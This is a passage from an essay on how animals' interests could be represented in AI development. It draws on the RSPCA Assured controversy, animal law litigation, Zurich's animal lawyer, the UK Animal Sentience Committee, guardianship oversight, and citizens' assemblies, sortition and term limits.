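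The fifth statement comes from a formula in which an animal's welfare range equals its number of neurons raised to the power *n*. If one animal has 100 times as many neurons as another, its welfare range is 100 times as large when *n* is 1, ten times as large when *n* is 0.5, and the same when *n* is 0. The author thinks it only slightly more likely than not that *n* is below 1, and doubts whether the formula makes sense at all. A colleague's estimates of how much a human can feel compared with a chicken range from the same amount to about 100,000 times as much.

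Giving these numbers is more candid than most statements of principle, and the author also mentions a colleague's complaint that the post misrepresents a philosophical theory. But a credence doesn't show what would change someone's mind. The post gives no reasons for the 70% on slaughter, so a reader can't tell whether it would fall if farms became much better or whether it depends on a moral principle.

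Two of the statements could also conflict. Anima International imagines future farmers breeding conscious animals that enjoy life inside factory farms. An AI whose only goal was to increase happiness might support these farms, while one that aimed to abolish slaughter would oppose them. The author favours both goals, by 85% and 70%, but an AI with both would need some way to choose between them.

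Training would probably lose the uncertainty anyway. The author expects current methods to teach a model moral beliefs in something close to an on-or-off form, and notes that a model might learn to recite "98%" without acting accordingly. Suppose a developer turned the five statements with credences above 50% into firm rules. If their chances of being right were independent, the chance that all five were right would be:

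0.999 × 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.55 ≈ 0.32

The real chance could be higher, because the beliefs are related. Still, a set of rules that each seem more likely right than wrong can easily contain a mistake. Anima International proposes looking for the smallest set of general values that would make the future go well for animals, and perhaps leaving the harder questions to more capable AIs. This would keep the 55% belief out of the model, but it assumes that a future AI would answer such questions better, which the author isn't sure of.

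### The RSPCA's farm label

The choice between better farming and no farming has divided the RSPCA, Britain's best-known animal charity. Its RSPCA Assured scheme puts the charity's name on meat, eggs and fish from farms that meet its standards. In 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising released footage from more than 40 UK farms in the scheme, including chicks dying in sheds and dead pigs that workers had left for days, as The Grocer reported. Vets, animal welfare professors and lawyers who reviewed the evidence for Animal Rising counted 280 breaches of the law, according to TABLE. The RSPCA's president, Chris Packham, called for the scheme to be suspended.

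Ethical Globe's *Why schemes like RSPCA Assured are welfare washing a hopeless existence* accuses the RSPCA of a conflict of interest because it both defends farmed animals and lends its name to farm products. The Grocer reports that the scheme covers about 13% of the livestock market and wants to reach 50%. A charity that wants more farms to join its scheme has a reason to find few faults with the farms already in it, and any scandal in the scheme also damages the charity's reputation.

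The RSPCA replied that leaving the scheme would let the rest of the industry "off the hook" and risk a race to the bottom in welfare. RSPCA Assured says it wants a world in which nobody needs the scheme. The RSPCA visited the member farms that Animal Rising had identified and commissioned a review from the consultancy Crowe, which included unannounced visits. RSPCA Assured says the review of 200 member farms found the scheme "operating effectively". That finding is somewhat weaker because the RSPCA chose the reviewer. Testing whether the label makes animals better off would also require comparing these farms with similar ones outside the scheme.

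The test for doctrine applies to both sides. The RSPCA should be willing to close the scheme if a fair comparison found no benefit to the animals, and its critics should consider what they would do if the comparison found a large benefit. Civil Society's *RSPCA reviews farming certification scheme as rebrand adverts investigated* describes an open letter that asked the charity to drop the scheme and promote a "transition away from farming animals". People who want to end all animal farming would probably oppose the label even if every member farm obeyed every rule. Their case against the label doesn't depend on the footage, though the footage is still evidence of what happened on those farms.

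### One client or the whole cause

Lawyers face a similar conflict when they represent an animal and also want to change the law for all animals. This is a form of cause lawyering, which *Cause Lawyering for the Caged* defines as using legal skills for goals that go beyond serving the client. Unlike a human client, an animal can't refuse to become a test case.

Liebman, in *Representing Animals*, considers representation both dangerous and necessary. A lawyer may misdescribe an animal, or reinforce the idea that it is a passive creature for whom humans must always speak. But staying silent would leave the animal with no defence against people who exploit it. Liebman therefore asks lawyers to combine zeal with humility, and to use knowledge of animal behaviour when deciding what is in animals' individual and collective interests. Alef (2026), in a summary of *Representing Animals*, lists the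 questions lawyers should ask themselves: why they want to speak, from what position, to whom they are accountable, and what effect their words have. A trustee for animals in AI could ask the same questions, though the answer to the third may be that nobody can hold the trustee to account.

The interests of individual animals can conflict with those of animals as a group. In 2017 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal group, asked a Connecticut court to recognise three elephants at the Commerford Zoo as legal persons and send them to a sanctuary. The court called the petition "wholly frivolous". Two of the elephants, Karen and Beulah, died in 2019 while the case continued. Dayton-Woods, in *A Critical Moral Dilemma Within Animal Law Impact Litigation*, argues that the lawyers might have saved them with a more conventional claim under the Endangered Species Act, but left it out because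 they wanted a precedent on personhood. She cites a similar claim that succeeded for big cats, but that ruling came in 2020, after both elephants had died, so it doesn't show that a court would have acted in time to save them.

Dayton-Woods nevertheless defends the group's choice, because a precedent could help far more animals than one zoo holds. Her argument also needs an estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the personhood case had a 1% chance of winning and the conventional claim had a 50% chance of freeing all three elephants. If each freed animal benefited equally, the precedent would have to free more than 150 animals to be the better choice, which it might well do. But if the lawyers never lowered their 1% estimate after repeated defeats, they would be following a doctrine. They would also need a reason for not filing both claims if they could have done so.

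She proposes a professional rule that would let lawyers consider the long-term interests of the whole species as well as their client's. Without one, she writes, animal lawyers have only their consciences and "the wishes of donors" to guide them. Her rule would still allow the same choice, but the lawyers would have to weigh the harm to the elephants.

Judges sometimes suspect that an advocacy group is serving its cause rather than the animal it represents. In 2018 a US appeals court rejected a copyright claim that PETA had brought for Naruto, a macaque who took pictures of himself with a photographer's camera (Justia, *Naruto v. Slater*, 2018). PETA had tried to drop the appeal before the court ruled. Shu's *Going Bananas Over Standing* reports that one judge wrote that PETA's "real motivation" was to advance its own interests. This was the judge's inference, but copyright could benefit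 a macaque only if someone spent the money on him.

An advocate on an AI panel could face the same choice. A developer might offer to fix a fault in a farm-management system that leaves hens too hot, while the advocate's organisation wants to hold out for a general commitment to animals in the model's constitution. As with the cost to farmers, the panel should record what would help the hens most before anyone mentions the campaign.

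### The charge of propaganda

Some critics object to any attempt to make AI more favourable to animals. Science and Culture Today's *"Moral Philosopher" Decries AI "Speciesism"* responds to the Nautilus article that the philosopher Peter Singer co-wrote on AI's bias against animals. Singer had complained that a legal AI might treat animals as property. The critic replies that the law does treat them as property, so an AI that said otherwise would be unreliable. The critic also argues that an AI with Singer's values would be a "propaganda machine", and that people who want a steak recipe should be able to get one.

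This objection is strongest when it concerns consent. Millions of people use the same few models, and most of these people do not accept that a pig's interests count as much as a person's. Even if the belief in equal weight were true, it would be troubling for a small group that nobody chose to build it into the models, because it would influence users who had never agreed to it and might never notice.

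Some of the advocates' plans support the objection. Anima International suggests joining with people who care about digital minds to promote compassion for every being that can suffer, without emphasising animals, because emphasising them could cause resistance. Users also could not see Brazilek and Tidmarsh's training documents. Volunteers who edit Wikipedia to improve what models learn about animals are less open to the objection because, according to Anima International, other editors quickly remove unsupported or biased changes.

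The advocates have two good replies. The first is that they don't profit from animal use, whereas the farmers and researchers who would otherwise advise a developer often do. The second is that a model nobody has adjusted isn't neutral. The Nautilus article reports that models readily gave recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs, although pigs and chickens can suffer too. That is a moral position about which animals people may eat, and users never agreed to it either. Companies also make such choices deliberately. Anima International reports that OpenAI's rules for its models use an answer about animal welfare as an example of an "overly moralistic tone".

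The first reply is only partly right. Advocates have salaries, donors and reputations to protect, and the RSPCA has a food label. The second shows that a developer has to choose some view of animals, but it doesn't show that the advocates' view is the right one or excuse them for hiding it. If existing models favour dogs over pigs, that is a reason to examine the preference, which a farmer and an advocate could both do.

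How much a developer should build into a model depends partly on what the model is doing. Anima International observes that preventing cruelty has wide public support but veganism does not. A model could therefore give a steak recipe to someone who asks for one, and still consider how the cattle lived when it chooses a supplier for a school. If a user asked whether killing animals for food is wrong, it could explain why even animal advocates disagree. Most people have never seen inside a chicken shed, so public opinion is a poor guide to what animals need, and trustees should still be free to press for more than the public supports. They should publish what they ask for, the evidence and moral principles behind it, and the names of their funders.

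## Discretion that no animal can challenge

Trustees who publish their evidence and their funders' names can be criticized, but they can ignore the criticism unless someone has the power to act on it. Most people who make decisions for others face someone with that power, but a trustee for animals may not.

### What accountability consists of

A woman who hires a lawyer to sell her house authorises him by choosing him and telling him what she wants. If he recommends accepting a low offer, she can demand his reasons, judge them, and replace him if they are bad. A hen can't do any of this with her trustee. Her injuries may help someone else judge the trustee's work, but she can't connect them with a decision or with the person who made it.

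Other people therefore have to authorise the trustee, demand reasons, judge those reasons and, if necessary, remove the trustee on the animal's behalf. They have interests of their own, and they may not know that anything is wrong. A cheated client usually complains, but an animal's trustee could do the job badly for years without any complaint from the animals.

### Why elections protect people better than animals

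Vink explains the problem with an argument from the philosopher James Mill. Mill assumed that people with power will take what they want from others unless something stops them. But a community can't have an interest opposed to its own, so representatives who share its interests will tend to serve it even when they are thinking of themselves. A councillor who drinks the town's water, for example, has a selfish reason to keep it clean. Where their interests differ from the voters', representatives still have a reason to serve the voters, because they want to be re-elected.

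Neither protection works for hens. Their trustee doesn't live in the barn, and may have to pay more for eggs if the hens get more space. The hens can't vote the trustee out. Vink adds that a trustee needs wide discretion, including the power to overrule what animals seem to want, and that wide discretion is easy to abuse.

If people elected the trustee on the hens' behalf, the trustee would have to please voters who buy eggs. A single fixed term would remove the pressure to win re-election, but voters would still choose a candidate who suited them, and the trustee would answer to nobody once elected.

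Vink also considers screening candidates with a law that could favour people who have volunteered at an animal shelter and exclude butchers, farmers and anyone convicted of cruelty. But nobody has shown that these facts predict who will represent animals well, and a vet who doesn't care about animals would pass as easily as one who does. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli found another problem in proposals to represent future people. Allowing only members of environmental groups to speak for future people would favour the belief that preserving nature is best for them, and shut out anyone who thought genetically modified crops would help them more. Admitting only members of animal groups could lead to ideological capture in the same way.

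The political theorist Kimberly Smith is more willing to trust the representative's conscience, and expects animal groups to shame anyone who neglects the job. Vink replies that a trustee who stops caring could ignore these groups. Shaming probably works on trustees who need the goodwill of animal groups, but it would have little effect on a company employee whose manager is pleased with the results.

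### Five substitutes

No single arrangement replaces the animals' missing powers, but several can replace part of them:

| Substitute | Who acts | What they know | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of loyalty and care | A court, once someone brings a case | Evidence of payments, conflicts and carelessness | A higher court |
| Published reasons | Scientists, journalists and advocates | Whatever the trustee publishes | Other critics, informally |
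| Review and removal | A second body | The trustee's files and its own inquiries | Whoever appoints that body |
| Outsiders' right to sue | An animal group or another outsider | Public records, and documents the court orders released | The judge |
| Duty to answer | The government or company the trustee advises | The trustee's report | Parliament or the public |

The law already imposes fiduciary duties of loyalty and care on many people who manage someone else's affairs. The duty of loyalty forbids them from using the position to benefit themselves or a third party, and the duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention. A trustee reviewing an AI system for henhouses could not secretly take fees from its maker, and would have to read the research on hens before approving it. Loyalty is easier to enforce because a court can establish that someone took a payment, whereas competent experts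 often disagree about what hens need.

Someone still has to bring the case. When an owner leaves money in trust for a pet's care, American law lets a court appoint a separate person to enforce the trust. An AI developer could copy this by giving someone outside the panel the job of challenging its members.

Publishing a trustee's reasons makes every other check easier. Vink worries about a trustee who privately weighs the interests of foxes against those of rabbits, because an animal the trustee forgets has no other way to be considered. If the trustee has to list the species considered, a reader can at least notice that one is missing. A trustee can still invent good reasons after making the decision, so the reviewer also needs the working papers.

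A second body could read those papers and dismiss the trustee. Vink objects that its members would have to care about animals too, so the problem of choosing the right people returns. This is true, but imperfect reviewers can still help. If one reviewer misses half of all serious abuses and a second independently misses half, only a quarter go undetected. But the second adds almost nothing if both share the trustee's blind spot. Vink demands near certainty that a bad trustee can't do serious harm, but accepts that elections only keep the abuse of people within reasonable bounds. Animals' greater vulnerability is a reason to add safeguards, not to reject every safeguard that sometimes fails.

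Vink raises a separate objection to review by courts. Detailed legal instructions to trustees couldn't cover every conflict between animals, and legislators who depend on human votes would have to write them. If the law merely told trustees to represent animals, judges would have to make political decisions. But a law can fall between these extremes. New Zealand's High Court could test the farrowing-crate rules against the purpose of the law without deciding for itself how pigs should be kept, though only because outsiders were able to sue. Many courts will hear a case only from someone the decision has harmed, which can exclude people who sue on behalf of animals. No AI developer is known to have given outsiders a right to challenge how it treats animals' interests.

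### Zurich's lawyer for animals

In 1991, 83% of voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich approved a public lawyer for animals. The lawyer represented abused animals in criminal proceedings, as Swissinfo's *Lawyer lends his voice to the animals* describes. According to Voiceless' *Our interview with Antoine Goetschel*, animal welfare organisations nominated the lawyer and the cantonal government made the appointment. The organisations therefore had a say but could not install their candidate alone. The lawyer also had to persuade a judge, which limited the damage a bad lawyer could do.

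Ellner (2010) reports in *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* that the office was roughly a half-time job that paid 70,000 francs a year. Zurich handled between 92 and 190 criminal cases involving animals each year in the office's last decade, while Valais recorded six in total from 2001 to 2009. Zurich has four to five times as many people as Valais, which explains only a small part of the gap. An animal law foundation credited the lawyer for Zurich's higher number of cases and saw no sign that cantons with fewer cases had less cruelty. But Zurich's veterinary office could also take part in these cases, so the lawyer may not deserve all the credit. The number of cases also doesn't show whether animals suffered less.

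The office came to an end without anyone finding that the lawyer had failed the animals. In March 2010, Swiss voters considered a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer. The Swiss government called animal lawyers unnecessary. Shortly before the vote, the Zurich lawyer, Antoine Goetschel, represented a dead pike in a case against an angler accused of torturing it during a fight of about ten minutes. Goetschel regretted the attention this case received, since it wasn't typical of his work, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. In the referendum, 70.5% voted no, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed?*

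Goetschel had warned the campaigners that they were putting the existing office at risk. At almost the same time as the referendum, Zurich's parliament abolished the office by accident. Ellner reports that members approved a change to the animal protection law as part of a revision of criminal procedure, without noticing what it did. Goetschel's appointment ran until November 2011, but the job disappeared at the end of 2010. A lawyer in the veterinary office took over the work, with 40% of a full-time post set aside for it. The canton's chief vet expected to handle cases as before, but a pending proposal would have removed the veterinary office's right to appeal.

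The power to remove a trustee can hurt animals as well as protect them. An AI developer might dissolve an animal panel to save money or during a reorganisation, and the animals couldn't object. The panel's founding rules could require the developer to give several months' notice and publish its reasons.

### The UK's Animal Sentience Committee

The UK's Animal Sentience Committee examines how central government policies affect animals. Under the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, it can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to a policy's possible harm to animals. The minister responsible must respond to Parliament within three months, not counting longer parliamentary breaks. Freedom of information law applies to the committee, so outsiders can request its records.

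UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* points out that, under the Act, ministers can consider animal welfare and still decide that other things matter more. The committee's recommendations must also respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, thinks that much depends on who sits on the committee. A minister appoints the members and sets their terms, so the government chooses the people who scrutinise it, although the UK government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* says that the usual rules on fair recruitment apply.

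In spring 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee's website listed ten reports and six government responses. The list may be incomplete, so it doesn't prove that ministers ignored the other four. The committee had also published seven letters, on subjects such as food labelling and planning. Ministers don't have to answer a letter, as the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) acknowledged when it sent Parliament an opinion on how the law defines animals. When the committee chooses a letter over a report, it therefore gives up its main power, which is to make ministers respond.

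A report on glue traps shows what that power can achieve. England bans using these traps on rodents without a licence, but shops can still sell them. In March 2026 the committee recommended a ban on sales across the UK, partly because buyers might break the law without realising. The UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) came nearly six months later, which may still have met the deadline, allowing for parliamentary breaks. The government saw "merit" in the idea but wanted to see how Scotland's new ban worked first. It was confident that people in England were using fewer traps, because many suppliers had stopped selling them, but it gave no figures for traps used or animals caught.

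This is more useful than silence, because anyone can now see that the government accepts the problem, what it is waiting for and what evidence is missing. But the government set no date for a decision. An earlier report had a similar result. The Animal Sentience Committee said that Britain lacked an effective system for enforcing animal welfare law, and in its *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), Defra thanked the committee and pointed to a strategy it was developing. An AI developer could do better if it were required to accept or reject each recommendation and to set a date for any decision it postpones.

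### Guardians of incapacitated adults

In the United States, courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. These guardians have more formal supervision than most trustees for animals. The law defines their job, most states require regular reports, and a court oversees them. Many of the adults in their care also have relatives who can complain.

*Guardianships* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined how this supervision can fail. The GAO selected 20 closed cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in six of the cases and to oversee the guardian after the appointment in 12. In Missouri, a former taxi driver serving as a guardian embezzled more than $640,000 from a man with Alzheimer's disease, whom county workers found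 living in the guardian's filthy basement.

Investigators also tested how states screen guardians. They invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one who used a dead person's Social Security number, and met the certification requirements in all four states they tried. They had chosen states that didn't require fingerprint checks or long training courses. Neither these tests nor the 20 cases can show how common abuse is. In 2016 the GAO reported that nobody knew its extent nationally, because courts lacked basic data, such as how many older adults had guardians.

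Texas has since added auditors who check the courts as well as the guardians. If a judge's failure to act on an audit appears to be misconduct, officials can report the judge to a state commission. The Texas Judicial Branch's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers 7,590 reviewed cases, mostly from counties with a poor record. Of the 4,669 active cases, 34% didn't meet the reporting rules. The auditors found that 474 of the wards had died, about 6% of the cases reviewed. In the counties they revisited, compliance had improved by an average of 11%.

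Paperwork alone can't prove whether a ward is being treated well or badly. But a court that doesn't know a ward is dead is unlikely to know whether a living ward is being neglected. Applying this to animals is an inference, though the problem could easily be worse for them because they have no relatives who can complain to the court. A body that supervises an AI trustee would therefore need its own staff and evidence from the farms where the AI is used, as well as the trustee's reports.

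### Is it legitimate to speak for animals at all?

Some critics think better supervision can't solve the problem, because animals never agreed to have trustees. Sue Donaldson, a philosopher who works on animals and politics, makes a version of this argument in her discussion with Vink in *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2021). Men once claimed to govern on behalf of women, and empires on behalf of the people they colonised, and both said that those they ruled lacked the necessary mental abilities. Donaldson wants animals to take part in political institutions themselves. James Mill's record supports her suspicion of trustees, since he argued that most women didn't need the vote because their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands.

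Vink relies on the political philosopher John May's distinction between the people who control a government and everyone its decisions affect. Animals belong only to the second group, but a legitimate government still has to consider their interests. This answer works fairly well for AI. A developer can't avoid deciding how its model treats hens, so refusing to appoint a trustee would leave the decision with its staff, whom the hens didn't authorise either. Donaldson's examples are still a good reason to let evidence of what animals choose overturn a trustee's opinion. The trustee's authority should also be narrow. Vink notes that animals' trustees have no mandate to decide the human retirement age, and by the same reasoning, a panel representing animals in AI development should have no vote on the model's privacy rules.

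A different objection is that trustees are either unnecessary or dangerous. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024) raise it in *Representing Animals: Moral and Epistemic Limits for Protection Against Cruelty* against philosophers who say that animals' interests are simple and obvious. If so, they argue, the constitution can protect those interests directly, and a representative has nothing to decide. If the interests are open to debate, people with other motives can claim to speak for the animals. Portuguese bullfighters already claim to be the bull's true representatives, because they respect its nature as a fighter.

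Animals can't challenge a trustee's decisions, which is a good reason to put some protections beyond a trustee's reach. A panel of trustees shouldn't be able to vote to let an AI help someone torture a dog. But even a clear law needs people to enforce it. Swiss animal protection law covered Valais as well as Zurich, but Valais recorded only six cases in nine years. Many decisions are also less clear. An AI that manages a henhouse may have to choose between giving the hens outdoor access and protecting them from foxes, and a general right not to be harmed won't settle that choice.

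The hardest problem is that strict accountability to people brings human interests back into the trustees' decisions. Trustees who can lose their jobs for raising the price of eggs will learn to avoid raising it. It helps to separate review of a trustee's conduct from review of the trustee's conclusions. A reviewer can dismiss a trustee for hiding a payment, ignoring evidence or refusing to give reasons, but not for reaching a conclusion that costs people money. The developer can still reject the conclusion if it says so openly. The separation will never be perfect, because a hostile reviewer can always describe an unwelcome conclusion as careless, which is another reason to let someone outside the company hear the trustee's appeal.

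### When the choice is trained into a model

All these offices deal with decisions that people can usually trace and often reverse. Tracing and reversing them is harder when a trustee's judgment becomes part of an AI. Nobody is known to have tested how to hold such a trustee accountable, so the rest is inference from the older offices and from the way developers train models.

A trustee might label 2,000 pairs of answers and consistently prefer the one that says to leave wild animals alone. Training on these labels slightly changes a vast number of the model's internal settings, which millions of other examples have also shaped, and the settings contain no record of who changed them. If the model later advises a park against treating sick deer, a critic can't easily tell whether the advice comes from the trustee's labels, the developer's principles or ordinary text from the internet.

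Developers should therefore record every trustee input before they use it, noting who supplied it, why, on what evidence, who funded it and which versions of the model it is for. They could also train two small models, one with the input and one without, and let outsiders compare them. The input may affect a small model differently from a large one, but the comparison would give a reviewer more evidence than the trustee's own account.

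Reversing a choice is harder still. Goetschel stopped influencing new cases when his job ended, but a dismissed trustee's labels can go on influencing a model's answers until the developer retrains or replaces it. The developer can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It may also train its next model on the old one's answers and pass on the mistake. More training can weaken an earlier influence, as it did with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animal welfare, but it could also erase a good one without anyone deciding to.

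Review should therefore happen before training whenever possible. A government can take six months to answer a report on glue traps, but an AI developer may have released a new model by then. Vink mentions Tine Stein's proposal for an ecological council that could suspend legislation but not cancel it. An outside reviewer could similarly be allowed to delay a training run or a release for a few weeks while the developer answers a serious objection. The developer could then go ahead, but would have to publish its answer.

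Some judgments don't need to be trained into a model. If a farm-management system looks up species weights in a published table, the developer can correct a mistake in an afternoon. But a model can't learn from a table to notice that an order for cheap eggs affects hens, so people will still have to shape much of its behaviour through labels and examples. Reviewers should check samples of these labels and examples especially closely, because the judgments in them are the hardest to see or undo afterwards.

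## Random selection and term limits

A company that appoints its own trustees can pick people who already agree with it. Random selection, also called sortition, removes most of that choice by filling seats by lottery. Term limits make trustees leave before they grow too close to the people they deal with. No AI developer has publicly said it uses either method for people who speak for animals. The best evidence comes from a British assembly on animal welfare and from American state legislatures, so applying it to AI is an inference.

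### How a selection lottery works

In 2025 the RSPCA held a citizens' assembly, a process in which members of the public study an issue together and recommend what to do. Claudia Fernandez de Cordoba, a researcher who did not help run it, describes the lottery used to select its members in a 2026 case study for Participedia, an online collection of such exercises.

The organisers posted 15,600 letters to randomly chosen households in England and Wales. They sent 20% of the letters to the most deprived areas, where fewer people usually reply, and spread the rest across both countries. The letter said that recipients did not need to know about animals or be especially interested in them. Members would receive £300.

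Fewer than the expected 1% of households replied, so the organisers emailed people on a database kept by the Sortition Foundation, which runs such lotteries. These people had taken part in similar events or said they would like to. In the end 336 people registered.

The next step was a stratified draw, which picks people at random but makes the group match the population on chosen traits, in this case age, gender, region, education and attitudes toward animals. Without matching on attitudes, the group could easily have been mostly animal lovers. The first draw used only people who had answered a letter. Replacements for those who later dropped out came from both the letter respondents and the database. Forty-four people took part.

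The weak point is the low response. One per cent of 15,600 is 156, so unless many people replied late, more than half of the 336 came from the database, whose names had not been drawn at random from the population. The people who answered a letter were unusual too, because about 99% of households didn't. A stratified draw can correct for age but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for citizens' assemblies. One member, McKeown (2025), writes in *Why I’m telling government it’s ‘time to walk the walk’* that he volunteered partly because a friend had recommended a book on the subject.

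More people drop out during the process. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?* describes a jury in England that began with 7,000 random addresses and recruited 34 people, 28 of whom voted on the final day.

### What a larger panel can correct

Suppose each member of a panel scores, from 0 to 100, how much a change to a tank would help the shrimps in it. Every member scores *b* points too low on average, because people tend to feel little for shrimps. Each member also makes a personal error, which averages zero, has variance *s*² and is independent of the other members' errors. When the panel averages its scores, the personal errors partly cancel out. The shared bias doesn't, because everyone errs in the same direction. For a panel of *n* members, the expected squared error is:

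*b*² + *s*²/*n*

If *s* is 20, the formula gives these errors:

| Members | Shared bias of 10 points | Shared bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 425 |
| 12 | 133 | 58 |
| 44 | 109 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 100.4 | 25.4 |

If panel members share a bias of 10 points, the panel's mean squared error cannot fall below 100, however large the panel is. A panel of 12 with half that bias does much better than a panel of 1,000 with all of it. The public's preference for familiar and appealing species is a shared bias, so a panel chosen by lottery will reproduce it.

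Averaging helps less if members influence one another or all hear the same mistaken speaker. If a fifth of the variance in their personal errors comes from a shared source, the expected squared error for 44 members rises from 109 to 187, slightly worse than for five members who judge independently.

### The odds of drawing a captured panel

A lottery does better against capture, provided that most of the pool is free of it. Imagine that a developer draws 12 trustees from a large pool in which 30% of people favour an interested party, such as a farm company or a campaign group. A captured majority would need at least seven of the 12 seats. The chance of that is:

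Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(12 − *k*), for *k* from 7 to 12 ≈ 0.04

A randomly selected panel would have a captured majority about 4% of the time, and a random panel of 44 only about 0.2% of the time. Someone who could choose the members could produce a captured majority every time.

If most of the pool is captured, a larger panel is more likely to have a captured majority, because a larger sample resembles the pool more closely. If the share is 60%, the chance is about 67% for a panel of 12 and about 88% for a panel of 44. A developer that wants expert trustees might hold its lottery among scientists who study farmed pigs. If most of them depend on the industry for grants, the panel would probably lean toward the industry even if the draw was fair. Drawing from the general public avoids this, but most of the members would know little about pigs.

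If a panel of 12 needs 75% to act, any four members can block a decision. If 30% of the pool is captured, the chance of drawing at least four captured members is about 51%. A developer should therefore consider which decisions need the high threshold. Requiring 75% to approve a new henhouse system would stop farming interests from pushing it through with a bare majority, but requiring the same to add a protection for hens would let those interests block it with four votes.

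### What the RSPCA's assembly decided

The 44 members met six times between May and July 2025, partly online, for about 25 hours in total. Eighteen speakers told them about pets, farming, wildlife, and the moral and legal status of animals. The members drafted recommendations in small groups, received comments from outside organisations on whether the drafts were realistic, and then voted. Fifteen recommendations received the 75% support needed to pass, most of them reportedly with more than 90%.

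The RSPCA's *Animal Futures* sets out the assembly's recommendations and the charity's replies. Members wanted bans on cages for all livestock and on shooting animals for sport, and a clear plan for phasing out intensive farming by 2035. The RSPCA agreed with much of this but called the 2035 date "highly ambitious" and preferred a longer timetable. The assembly included an abattoir worker and still went further than the RSPCA, which suggests that the charity did not control the outcome, although it paid for the process.

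The RSPCA also disagreed with members about several methods. Members wanted to cap supermarkets' profit margins on higher-welfare meat, but the RSPCA thought other incentives for farmers would work better. Members also wanted packaging to carry codes linking to pictures of the animals' living conditions, which the RSPCA doubted was practical. They proposed a separate regulator for pets, but the RSPCA preferred to give local authorities more money for enforcement.

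Members also suggested that schools could share pets to help children learn about animal welfare. The RSPCA replied that classrooms can be noisy and stressful for animals, and that the pets might spend long periods alone. The RSPCA is probably right, and averaging can't correct this kind of mistake, because even members who care about both children and animals can easily overlook what a classroom is like for a rabbit.

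One proposal failed with 73% of the vote, one vote short if all 44 members voted. Its aim was to help farmers adopt technology for monitoring animals, such as AI that tracks how chickens move, and to have them see it as support rather than a way to police them. The RSPCA reported that the proposal had failed but published it anyway, followed by its own recommendations. It recommended a code of practice on AI and animal welfare, and an assessment by the government's AI Safety Institute of how AI affects animals. Both may be good ideas, but neither was in the failed proposal. Whoever commissions an assembly can decide which of its ideas to carry forward and what to add to them.

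While the assembly was meeting, the RSPCA said that the results would guide its campaigns. An RSPCA official later declared in *Citizens’ Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025) that "the voice of the public is now clear". That overstates the result, because the assembly shows what 44 people thought after 25 hours of study, and most of the public has not studied the subject.

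The assembly's evaluation covered whether members felt heard, informed and respected. Most felt they had a chance to speak, though seven said some people talked more than others. But as Fernandez de Cordoba points out, the evaluation didn't cover whether the assembly had represented animals well. Some exercises asked members to imagine an animal's point of view, but nobody had the job of speaking for the animals. The evaluation is good evidence of how the assembly treated its members, but it provides almost no evidence of how accurately they judged what animals need.

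Future organisers could test members' knowledge before and after an assembly, and ask independent animal scientists to assess its recommendations. A project by the University of Sydney and DemocracyNext, a group that works on citizens' assemblies, may provide better evidence. The partners are looking for a European assembly on climate or biodiversity in 2026 or 2027 where they can test ways to include nonhumans in decisions.

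### Cochrane's representatives for animals

Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist, would give citizens' assemblies a different job. In his book *Sentientist Politics*, he proposes that legislatures include representatives who work only for animals, both wild and domesticated, because he expects politicians who also represent people to neglect animals. These representatives would train in "good listening" and have to spend time with the animals.

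Cochrane wants these representatives to be elected rather than chosen by lottery. His outline of the book, from the same symposium as Milburn's *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020), calls for periodic elections so that someone can hold them to account. To limit the influence of voters' self-interest, he suggests that citizens' assemblies make the choice after questioning the candidates, reviewing their performance and discussing who would be the best trustee available. In a shorter account for the University of Sheffield, he admits that it is hard to make such representatives effective and accountable, and to manage conflicts between animals.

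This division of work is sensible because the candidates can be experts, while the people who choose among them need only enough knowledge to compare them. If a lottery picked those people and they went home after the vote, an interested company would have little time to win them over. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes a similar system for legislatures, in which large, randomly selected juries would choose among bills and appointees that elected politicians had put forward. The juries would be short-lived, because a randomly selected body could become as insular and corrupt as an elected one.

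Anyone trying to capture the process would then target the list of candidates. A jury can't choose a good trustee if every name on its list comes from the same trade association. An AI developer that copied this design should take nominations from farmers, animal scientists and advocates, and let the jury reject the whole list.

### What term limits changed in American states

Term limits reduce trustees' personal ties to the industry, but they also reduce trustees' expertise. A trustee who reviews farm-management systems for 15 years will get to know the developer's engineers and the farms that supply its data, and some of these people may become friends or possible employers. The trustee will also learn which welfare studies are weak and which questions the engineers prefer to avoid.

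*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviewed the research on the 15 American state legislatures that had term limits at the time. The limits ranged from 6 to 12 years, most commonly 8. They could bring in many beginners at once. In 1998, 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new.

Term limits changed legislators' relations with lobbyists in two opposing ways. New legislators know less about policy, so they rely more on what lobbyists tell them. But lobbyists lose their long relationships with powerful veteran legislators and have to make their case again to newcomers, who tend to be more suspicious of them. Niemi and Rulison think this partly offsets the lobbyists' advantage in knowledge.

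Power shifted more clearly to governors and government agencies. Lobbyists in five states with term limits reported this shift in *On the Outside Looking In*. Their account could be self-serving, but Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, found the same shift when they surveyed legislators in all 50 states. Legislatures with term limits also supervised government agencies less closely. The equivalent for an AI panel would be a shift of power to the developer's managers and permanent staff, whom the panel is supposed to check.

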